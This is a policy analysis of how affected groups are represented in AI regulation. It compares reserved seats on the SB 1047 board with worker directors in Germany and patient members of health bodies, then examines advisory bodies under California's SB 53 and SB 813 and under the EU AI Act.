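| Question about the seat | Residents' organization in Philadelphia | Open-source seat in SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the group choose the member? | Yes | No; the governor would have |
| Does the member know things that the others don't? | Yes, about the neighborhood | Probably, about releasing and adapting models |
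| Does the member see the evidence in time to have it checked? | Yes; residents could attend all planning meetings | The bill gave no such right |
| Does the member have money for expert help? | Yes, more than $20,000 a month | The bill provided none |
| Must the others respond to an objection? | Yes, before a plan could go to the city council | No |
| Has the member changed a decision? | Too early to tell in 1969 | The board never met |

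Most of these questions can be answered by reading the law. Finding out whether a member changed a decision requires comparing the draft from before the member objected with the rule the board adopted. If the member cannot see the evidence or get an answer to an objection, the seat is probably token, even though the member's vote counts.

### Workers on German company boards

Researchers can rarely measure what a minority seat achieves because they seldom have similar boards without one for comparison. A political compromise in Germany happened to create such boards.

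Until 1994, German stock corporations generally had to give workers at least a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, which appoint and can dismiss executives. Parliament then ended the requirement for companies with up to 500 employees that incorporated on or after August 10 of that year. Older companies had to keep their worker directors.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies that incorporated in the two years before the change with those that did so in the two years after. They also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules had stayed the same, to check whether something else had changed in 1994. Companies did not seem to have timed their incorporation to avoid worker directors.

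After accounting for differences between their workers, companies with worker directors paid 0.4 to 2.3 percent more, but this could have been due to chance. The main comparison ruled out an effect above 4 percent. Workers also did not receive a larger share of what the companies earned. These companies had, if anything, more buildings and equipment, although some economists had predicted that owners would invest less if workers sat on the board.

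A third of the seats therefore did little for workers' pay, even though it was three times the share that SB 1047 gave open-source developers. The worker directors also had advantages that the open-source member would have lacked: their colleagues elected them, they had full rights to information, and unions offered them training.

The worker directors may still have had influence. They did not set wages directly, and unions often negotiated pay for a whole industry. Most votes on supervisory boards are reportedly unanimous, so voting records don't show whether workers give in to shareholders who would outvote them anyway or shareholders change their plans beforehand to win the workers' agreement.

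*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports similar results elsewhere. In 1991 Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Companies and workers negotiated the form of representation, and often chose information-sharing arrangements that gave workers less formal power than worker directors have in Germany. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose by more. Research on large French companies, where labor relations are more hostile, also found small effects. A comparison of ten major reforms across Europe found no significant effect on wages or economic growth, but its estimates were imprecise.

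Jäger and Schoefer offer three reasons for the small effects. Worker directors almost always hold a minority of seats, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European workers already have an informal say in decisions. Unions and labor laws may also already deal with the problems a board seat would address.

The first of these reasons applies directly to a reserved seat on an AI board. The other two apply less well, because open-source developers have no union to negotiate with the regulator for them and may have few informal ways to reach its staff. A seat could therefore increase their influence more than it did for German workers.

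An AI board's members would also vote directly on rules that affect their groups, whereas worker directors had only indirect influence over pay. But workers and shareholders both lose if their company fails, which gives them a reason to cooperate. An AI company and a member who wants stricter rules may not share such an interest. The German results are good evidence that a minority of seats doesn't guarantee a group what it wants, but they aren't enough to predict how an AI board would vote.

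### Patients and consumers on health bodies

Health bodies are closer to an AI regulator, because ordinary members have to deal with technical evidence. The research on them is weaker.

In a Canadian experiment, *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned communities to include or exclude patients when setting priorities for treating chronic illness. Groups with patients chose priorities that more closely matched two established models of good care, according to *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, which rated this the most rigorous study in its review. If patients had made no difference, a gap that large would have appeared less than 1 percent of the time.

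The experiment could not show whether local officials would carry out the priorities. It also tested discussion among patients and staff, so it is better evidence that outsiders can improve a group's thinking than that a single outsider can win a contested vote.

The FDA has much longer experience with reserved seats, but it is hard to learn much from it. Kanter and Mankowitz counted 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives at the drug committee meetings they studied. Each consumer representative attended at least five or six meetings on average, and each patient representative two or three, so the consumer representatives had more chance to learn how the committees worked. Daval and colleagues compared the committees' votes with the agency's decisions, but did not examine how patient, consumer or industry members had affected those votes. Neither study shows whether the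 reserved seats ever changed a drug decision.

Members without a vote may stop taking part. In *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany*, researchers interviewed people connected with the German committee that advises on which medicines pharmacies may sell without a prescription. One non-voting member said they felt they were "not a real member", and some non-voting members reportedly missed most meetings. Committee members wanted to hear from patients or consumers but thought the scientific discussion would be too difficult for them.

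Experts can also lack the knowledge to judge a question. The same German committee covers animal medicines, and one member admitted having "no idea what to vote for" when it considered drugs for snakes or fish. On SB 1047's board, the open-source member might have struggled to assess evidence about biological weapons, but the weapons expert might have struggled just as much to assess the liability of a company that adapts someone else's model.

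A group of civil-society members seems to have done better in Thailand. Members from civil-society organizations hold five of the 30 seats on the board that oversees the country's public health insurance. Organizations in nine fields, such as disability, labor and slum communities, choose the five. *Legislating for public accountability in universal health coverage, Thailand* gives their advocacy on the board some of the credit for expanding the scheme. This is the researchers' judgement of one country, with no similar board for comparison, and other members may have wanted the same changes. Still, the five could not have won anything without persuading other members, because they hold only a sixth of the seats.

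Even a well-informed member may not know the views of the people they represent. According to *Consumer input into health care*, consumer members bring first-hand knowledge of the health system, but one or two of them may not always represent consumers accurately. US rules require certain groups of doctors and hospitals that treat Medicare patients to have a patient on their governing boards. At one such group, run by Johns Hopkins Medicine, the patient member represented about 40,000 others. *Who represents me?* describes how the organization and its first patient representative set up a volunteer council of patients to review its policies. An open-source member could use a similar council to learn when start-ups and large companies disagree.

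### Can one member matter?

The case that SB 1047's reserved seats were token rests on more than arithmetic. The governor could have replaced any member who disagreed with him, and members would have had no right to see the evidence behind a rule and no staff to examine it.

The seat might even have left open-source developers worse off. Arnstein pointed out that participation without power lets officials claim that they considered every side. When developers complained about a rule, the agency could have replied that their own representative had helped approve it. Arnstein reported that some mayors boasted in private of hiring militant Black leaders to silence them and discredit them in their communities. A prominent critic of AI regulation who joined the board might likewise have felt obliged to tone down their public criticism.

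The best argument for a lone member is that people on a board listen to one another, so their votes are not independent. If the open-source member can always persuade one particular colleague to vote with her, the pair decides the result whenever the other seven split four to three either way. The chance of that is 70/128, or about 55 percent, twice the chance for a single vote. With two such colleagues, it rises to 78 percent.

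Knowledge can be enough to persuade people. Planners in Denver wanted to teach poor residents to be better shoppers, because local stores overcharged them. Residents explained that the stores also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a paycheck. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to create new credit institutions. The residents succeeded without having to outvote anyone because the planners wanted to help and had misunderstood the problem.

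How much influence a reserved seat gives depends on what the board disagrees about. If the other members support open models but haven't noticed that open-source developers can't comply with a rule, one informed member may well get it changed. If the others understand that a lower threshold will hurt open-source developers and think the added safety is worth it, better information won't change their minds, and the member has only one vote in nine. Open-source developers probably have the most to lose in disputes of the second kind, where the seat would give them the least influence.

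### Who speaks for the public

Some people worry more that reserved seats encourage members to bargain for their own groups than that the seats are weak. Suppose a seven-member board reserves four seats, one each for large businesses, small businesses, workers and another interest group. The large businesses want more time to report incidents, the small businesses want fewer audits, and the other two groups have requests of their own. If the four members support one another's requests, they have a majority.

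Suppose, with invented numbers, that each request is worth $10 million to the group that wants it and costs everyone else $15 million in added risk or expense. Together the four groups gain $40 million and other people lose $60 million. Each member can report a success to their group, and nobody has an incentive to add up the total.

*The Rise of the Consucrat*, an essay on consumer representation in health care, cites research finding that health consumer groups don't produce better health policy, because they press for action on particular diseases and treatments. The essay shows that representatives often have narrow aims, but not that they trade votes on a board, because it is about advocacy by patients' groups.

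SB 1047's board was less exposed to this problem than a board made up mostly of interest groups. Only two of its nine seats belonged to affected groups. To win a majority by trading votes, those two members would have needed the support of three experts or political appointees, who had no group of their own expecting a favor in return.

The California Legislature did include consumer and labor advocates elsewhere in the bill, among the 14 members of a consortium that would have planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium would have had no say over safety rules. A resident worried about a cyberattack on the local hospital would have had to rely on the board's experts and political appointees to consider that risk.

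A public-interest seat on the board might have helped, though its holder would also have had to decide whether to speak for residents who wanted cheaper AI products or those who wanted stricter tests. Leaving interest groups off the board might only move their bargaining into private lobbying. Public votes would at least let a reporter notice that the same four members kept supporting each other's exemptions.

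The more control a group has over its member, the less likely the seat is to be a token one, but the more likely the member is to bargain with others. A member whom open-source organizations could replace would have to get results for them, which might mean trading votes. SB 1047 avoided this by forbidding members to take instructions, but it left them dependent on the governor. Members would have less reason to trade votes to keep their jobs if they served a single fixed term and neither the group nor the governor could dismiss them without cause.

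## Advisory bodies and working groups in place of voting seats

A regulator can take advice from the people its rules affect without giving any of them a vote. California settled on this arrangement after its lawmakers twice proposed a board, and the European Union wrote it into its AI Act.

Officials can get advice in several ways. A standing forum has fixed members and meets regularly. An expert panel is made up of people officials choose for their knowledge. A working group takes on one job, such as drafting a standard, and usually disbands afterwards. Anyone can submit a public comment on a draft rule.

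Officials can invite far more people to advisory bodies and working groups than would fit on a board, including engineers who still work at frontier developers. The members' influence depends largely on whether officials must respond to their advice.

### SB 53 and the experts behind it

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom turned to a group of academics and policy researchers for advice on frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. It published a draft report in March 2025, took comments and finished the report in June. The report favored incident reporting, whistleblower protections, outside testing and more openness from developers about safety.

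Much of this went into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. SB 813 also put one of the panel's main recommendations, independent evaluation, into law, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The group therefore influenced two laws without a vote on either. It had an advantage most advisers lack, because the governor had asked for its help and could veto a bill that ignored its advice.

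SB 53 divided oversight of developers among the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General and the Department of Technology rather than giving it to a new board. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers and the public, as well as confidential summaries of how large developers assess the risks of models they use internally. The Department of Technology will make recommendations to the Legislature every year from January 2027.

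Existing offices can start quickly, but each has only part of the relevant information. For example, a run of incidents at companies just below the $500 million revenue threshold would be a good reason to lower it. The Office of Emergency Services would receive the incident reports, but the Department of Technology would prepare the recommendation, so the two would have to coordinate.

Open-source developers lost their seat, but SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to take account of input from the open-source community, academics, industry and government bodies. The department decides how to collect that input and doesn't have to reply to it.

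### A commission with seven seats

In March 2025, Senator McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, a California bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, with a plan for the Attorney General to approve private organizations that would certify AI models as safe. Certification would initially have protected developers from almost all injury claims, and consumer lawyers opposed that protection. The bill stalled in the Senate that May.

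McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the legal protection. The new version had a commission under the Government Operations Agency approve auditors, according to a Senate floor analysis. The June version moved the commission to the new Business and Consumer Services Agency and reserved five of its seven seats for businesses, workers and others. The other two went to the Attorney General and the president of the California Board of Accountancy, or their designees.

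The two business seats were open to any company that "develops or deploys" AI, so a hospital chain that used AI to read X-rays could have filled the large-business seat. Neither frontier developers nor open-source developers had a guaranteed place.

The commission would have written two kinds of voluntary standard: minimum standards for testing whether an AI system met the requirements of state law, and advanced standards for testing whether it went well beyond them.

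Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July that it would support the bill if legislators could appoint a "meaningful share" of the commission. Under the June text, the governor would have chosen five of the seven members. Encode cited the consortium that SB 53 set up to plan a public computing cluster. Legislative leaders choose six of the consortium's 14 members.

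McNerney agreed to let the Speaker choose the civil-society member and the Senate Rules Committee choose the workers' representative. But the same amendments replaced the president of the Board of Accountancy with an accountant chosen by the governor, so the governor's share fell only from five seats to four, still a majority. He also kept the power to fill both business seats, while legislative leaders would choose the two members most likely to criticize business.

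The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the commission itself, arguing that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and the many other fields the standards would have covered. It pointed out that established standards organizations bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

This is a strong argument against seven people drafting standards themselves, but a weaker one if specialists write the drafts and the commission votes on them. The committee suggested that arrangement in response, with a working group for each standard and formal rulemaking before adoption. Better drafting might still not have satisfied the Chamber. It wanted California to rely on national and international standards, and a year earlier it had objected to the Attorney General's role partly because that office lacked technical expertise.

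### How the commission disappeared

By August, the commission also had critics inside the state government. The Assembly's appropriations committee expected it to cost the new agency tens of millions of dollars on an ongoing basis, more than CAISSI's regular budget, and noted that the agency had opened only on July 1.

The Department of Technology had no duties under SB 813 but raised "serious concerns" about it. The department feared that the commission's standards would conflict with its own recommendations under SB 53, and that two state bodies would tire out the same people by consulting them on similar subjects.

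On August 24, a week before the legislative deadline, McNerney amended the bill to remove the commission and give its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The Senate's summary of the Assembly's changes mentioned that they "recast the responsibilities" of the Agency and the auditors but gave no reason.

Cost probably mattered, although the seven members would have cost little. The committee's estimate included outside AI experts, staff, office space and rulemaking. The August amendments should have saved some of that money by dropping the two kinds of standard. The Agency can now use standards that other organizations have written.

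The new arrangement also reduced the overlap, because the Government Operations Agency is the parent agency of the Department of Technology. One secretary can now settle disagreements between the people who advise on thresholds and those who approve auditors.

Legislators also dropped the commission's most political task, writing criteria for an "appropriate" level of risk. They had added a board to SB 1047 in 2024, when they let officials decide which models the law covered, and they removed a board in 2026, when there was less left to decide. Two bills in one state are weak evidence, but both are consistent with the idea that legislators want appointees to judge acceptable risk and are content to leave technical work to officials.

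The reduced bill had few opponents. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on August 30, and the Senate, which had passed the January version 31 to 7, agreed 37 to 0. In July, three business groups had opposed the bill or demanded changes. The Senate's August 30 list included only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance, and Anthropic was among the supporters. It is impossible to tell from the votes whether earlier opponents had disliked the commission or the standards it would have written.

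### The commission for children's online safety

From June until the August 24 amendments, SB 813 provided that if AB 1709 became law, AB 1709's e-Safety Advisory Commission would set the standards for AI auditors. That commission was designed for another purpose, but using it would have avoided creating a second one.

The April version of AB 1709, a California bill on children's use of social media, put an advisory commission in the state's Department of Justice, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1709* (2026). The commission would advise the Attorney General on carrying out and enforcing a ban on accounts for users under 16, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709* (2026). Legislators later replaced the account ban with a ban on "addictive" features such as endless scrolling but kept an advisory commission, as KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict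 social media features for kids* (2026) reports.

AB 1709 became law on September 10, the day after SB 813, according to CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026). SB 813 gives the e-Safety commission no role. If McNerney had left the link between them in place, a body set up to advise on children and social media would have been writing standards for audits of frontier models. Sharing a commission saves money, but members chosen for their knowledge of one subject may know little about the other.

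### Who has to be consulted under SB 813

The Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide what an auditor must show to become an "independent verification organization", the law's term for an auditor with proven skill in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

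The Agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, then report the groups' findings to the Legislature. The law also directs the Agency to consult "as appropriate with any of" a list of other groups, including universities, start-ups, and consumer, labor and civil-society organizations, so the Agency could comply without consulting a labor union.

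The change left some groups worse off than others. In July, workers and civil society each had a voting seat, but by September they were only on the optional list. AI companies had shared two seats with every business that uses AI, and the working groups must now include engineers from AI companies. Accountants went from a seat to the optional list on August 24 and lost their place on it two days later. The law doesn't mention open-source developers, who would have to take part as start-ups, academics or some other kind of stakeholder.

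Requiring working groups to include engineers from competing companies makes it harder for one developer to push through a criterion that only its favorite auditor can meet. The requirement helps less when all the developers want the same thing, such as cheaper audits.

Money is likely to cause such a dispute. The August 24 text defined an approved auditor as one with no financial dependence on the company it assessed. Two days later McNerney removed the word "financial" from that definition and let auditors charge the companies market rates, as long as the payment didn't depend on the audit's result.

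The Agency may have to decide how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The engineers might accept 60 percent because there are so few auditors, while the safety experts might want no more than 20 percent. The Agency could choose 60 percent, and legislators would learn from its report that the experts had disagreed. SB 813 itself would not require the Agency to explain its choice.

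California's general rulemaking law would probably require the agency to answer outside comments. An agency that wants to apply general criteria to outsiders must usually adopt them as a regulation, and SB 813 contains no exemption. The agency has to publish a draft, allow at least 45 days for comments, and respond in writing to each objection or recommendation about the proposal. A volunteer who objected that open-source projects could not meet a criterion would therefore get an answer.

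### Europe's three advisory bodies

The EU's AI Act separates its advisers by the kind of advice they give. National governments sit on the AI Board, interested groups on an advisory forum, and independent scientists on a scientific panel. None of these bodies can stop the European Commission from acting against the developer of a general-purpose model.

Each of the 27 member states sends one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, which it can renew once. The board gives opinions on how to apply the act and helps national authorities apply it consistently. Its members work for the authorities or ministries that enforce other parts of the act in their own countries, so the Commission has practical reasons to keep their support.

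The Commission chooses most of the advisory forum's members. It must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among commercial members, small and larger firms. Industry, start-ups, small companies, civil society and academia must all be represented. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and its three official standards bodies are permanent members.

A rule like this is hard to apply to open-source developers, whom the act does not list as a separate group. A company-funded software foundation would formally count as non-commercial, so appointing one could make the forum officially balanced while adding another member that depends on large companies.

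The forum must meet at least twice a year. It can write opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, so officials have a good deal of control over what it discusses. It must also publish an annual report, which gives members who feel ignored a way to complain in public.

The members of the scientific panel must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. In June 2025 it invited applications for up to 60 places. Keeping these experts separate from the forum avoids mixing the two roles, which SB 1047's industry seat combined.

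Unlike ordinary advisers, the panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the act's most heavily regulated class. Under the act, a model is presumed to belong in that class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can add a model below that threshold after an alert.

For example, if panel members find that a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations can break into hospital networks, their alert must set out the facts and the reasons for their suspicion. The Commission informs the AI Board, and can then demand documents from the developer, test the model or place it in the stricter class. The panel has no vote on these steps, and the Commission can choose to do nothing, but if an attack followed, officials would have to explain why they ignored a written warning from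 their own experts.

### Drafting the European code of practice

The EU's largest consultation on frontier AI produced a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and wrote three drafts before publishing the final code in July 2025.

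Participants could comment in writing on each draft, but model developers also had their own workshops with the experts writing it. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. They said other participants had few chances to speak and could often only vote for questions in large online meetings.

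The Commission had defended the workshops from the start, saying the code was mainly addressed to developers. It promised to share minutes with the other participants. The AI Act also gives the two groups different roles. The AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

Outsiders can read in the minutes what a company said, but they can't respond during the meeting, and the minutes leave out informal contacts. However, a drafter who wants to know whether a test is feasible has to ask someone who runs such tests, and that is hard to do in a meeting of 1,000 people.

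The results don't show who had more influence. The second draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third made that assessment optional, which disappointed civil-society groups. But the final code calls for developers of the most capable models to arrange outside evaluations in many cases, and Meta refused to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

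Regardless of the seating arrangements, developers had bargaining power that consumer groups lacked, because the voluntary code needed signatures and developers could refuse to sign. California's Agency could run into the same difficulty, because SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor. If the working groups recommend criteria that companies dislike, the companies can ignore the approved auditors.

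### Whose advice officials follow

Public comment is open to everyone, but businesses use it more. Yackee and Yackee's study of more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001 found that agencies changed rules to suit business commenters, and businesses sent over half of the comments. Agencies also appeared more responsive to business when it made up a larger share of the commenters. Public comment can therefore produce one-sided advice if one side has most of the staff to write it.

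Businesses may have had more influence partly because their comments contained better technical information, and it is not improper for an agency to correct a mistake that a comment points out. Most of the rules attracted little public attention. A rule on frontier models would probably attract more, which might bring in other commenters and weaken business influence. But AI companies have more technical information than most of their critics, which would strengthen their influence.

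In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents, and most meetings to be open to the public. The committee's advice must also be free of inappropriate influence from special interests or from the official who appointed its members.

Judges have found the balance rule difficult to enforce. In a 1989 case, the advocacy group Public Citizen challenged a federal committee on food safety that had members from the food industry but no consumer advocates. The appeals court let the committee stand, but its three judges each took a different view. One thought the committee was balanced enough, one thought the law gave courts no workable way to decide, and the third would have ruled for Public Citizen.

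A similar lawsuit over an AI committee would be at least as hard, because a judge would have to decide whether a safety researcher with a grant from an AI company balances an engineer from that company, and whether open-source developers count as a separate point of view. Europe's rule is more specific because it names the interests the Commission has to balance, but the Commission still decides which organization represents each one.

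Advisory bodies are also easy to abolish. The Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety board in 2024 that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. In January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. The European bodies and California's working groups are better protected because statutes require officials to convene them, but officials can still hold short meetings and ignore what people say.

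| Source of advice | Who chooses the advisers? | Who must be included? | What must officials do with the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input on SB 53's definitions | The Department of Technology decides whom to ask | Academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies | Take it into account |
| SB 813's working groups | The Government Operations Agency | Engineers from competing AI companies, and AI safety experts | Report the findings to the Legislature |
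| The EU's advisory forum | Mostly the European Commission | A balance of commercial and non-commercial interests | Nothing specific |
| The EU's scientific panel | The European Commission | Experts independent of AI developers | Inform the AI Board of an alert before using enforcement powers |
| Comments on a California regulation | Nobody; anyone can write | Nobody in particular | Answer objections and recommendations in writing |

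Funding groups to take part could balance the advice more than another membership rule would. California's Public Utilities Commission already requires utilities to pay the reasonable costs of groups that represent customers in its cases, if the groups make a substantial contribution to its decision. The utilities recover the money from their customers. An AI regulator could charge large developers a fee to cover similar costs, so that a volunteer who maintains open-source software could hire someone to check the testing data before the comment period closed.
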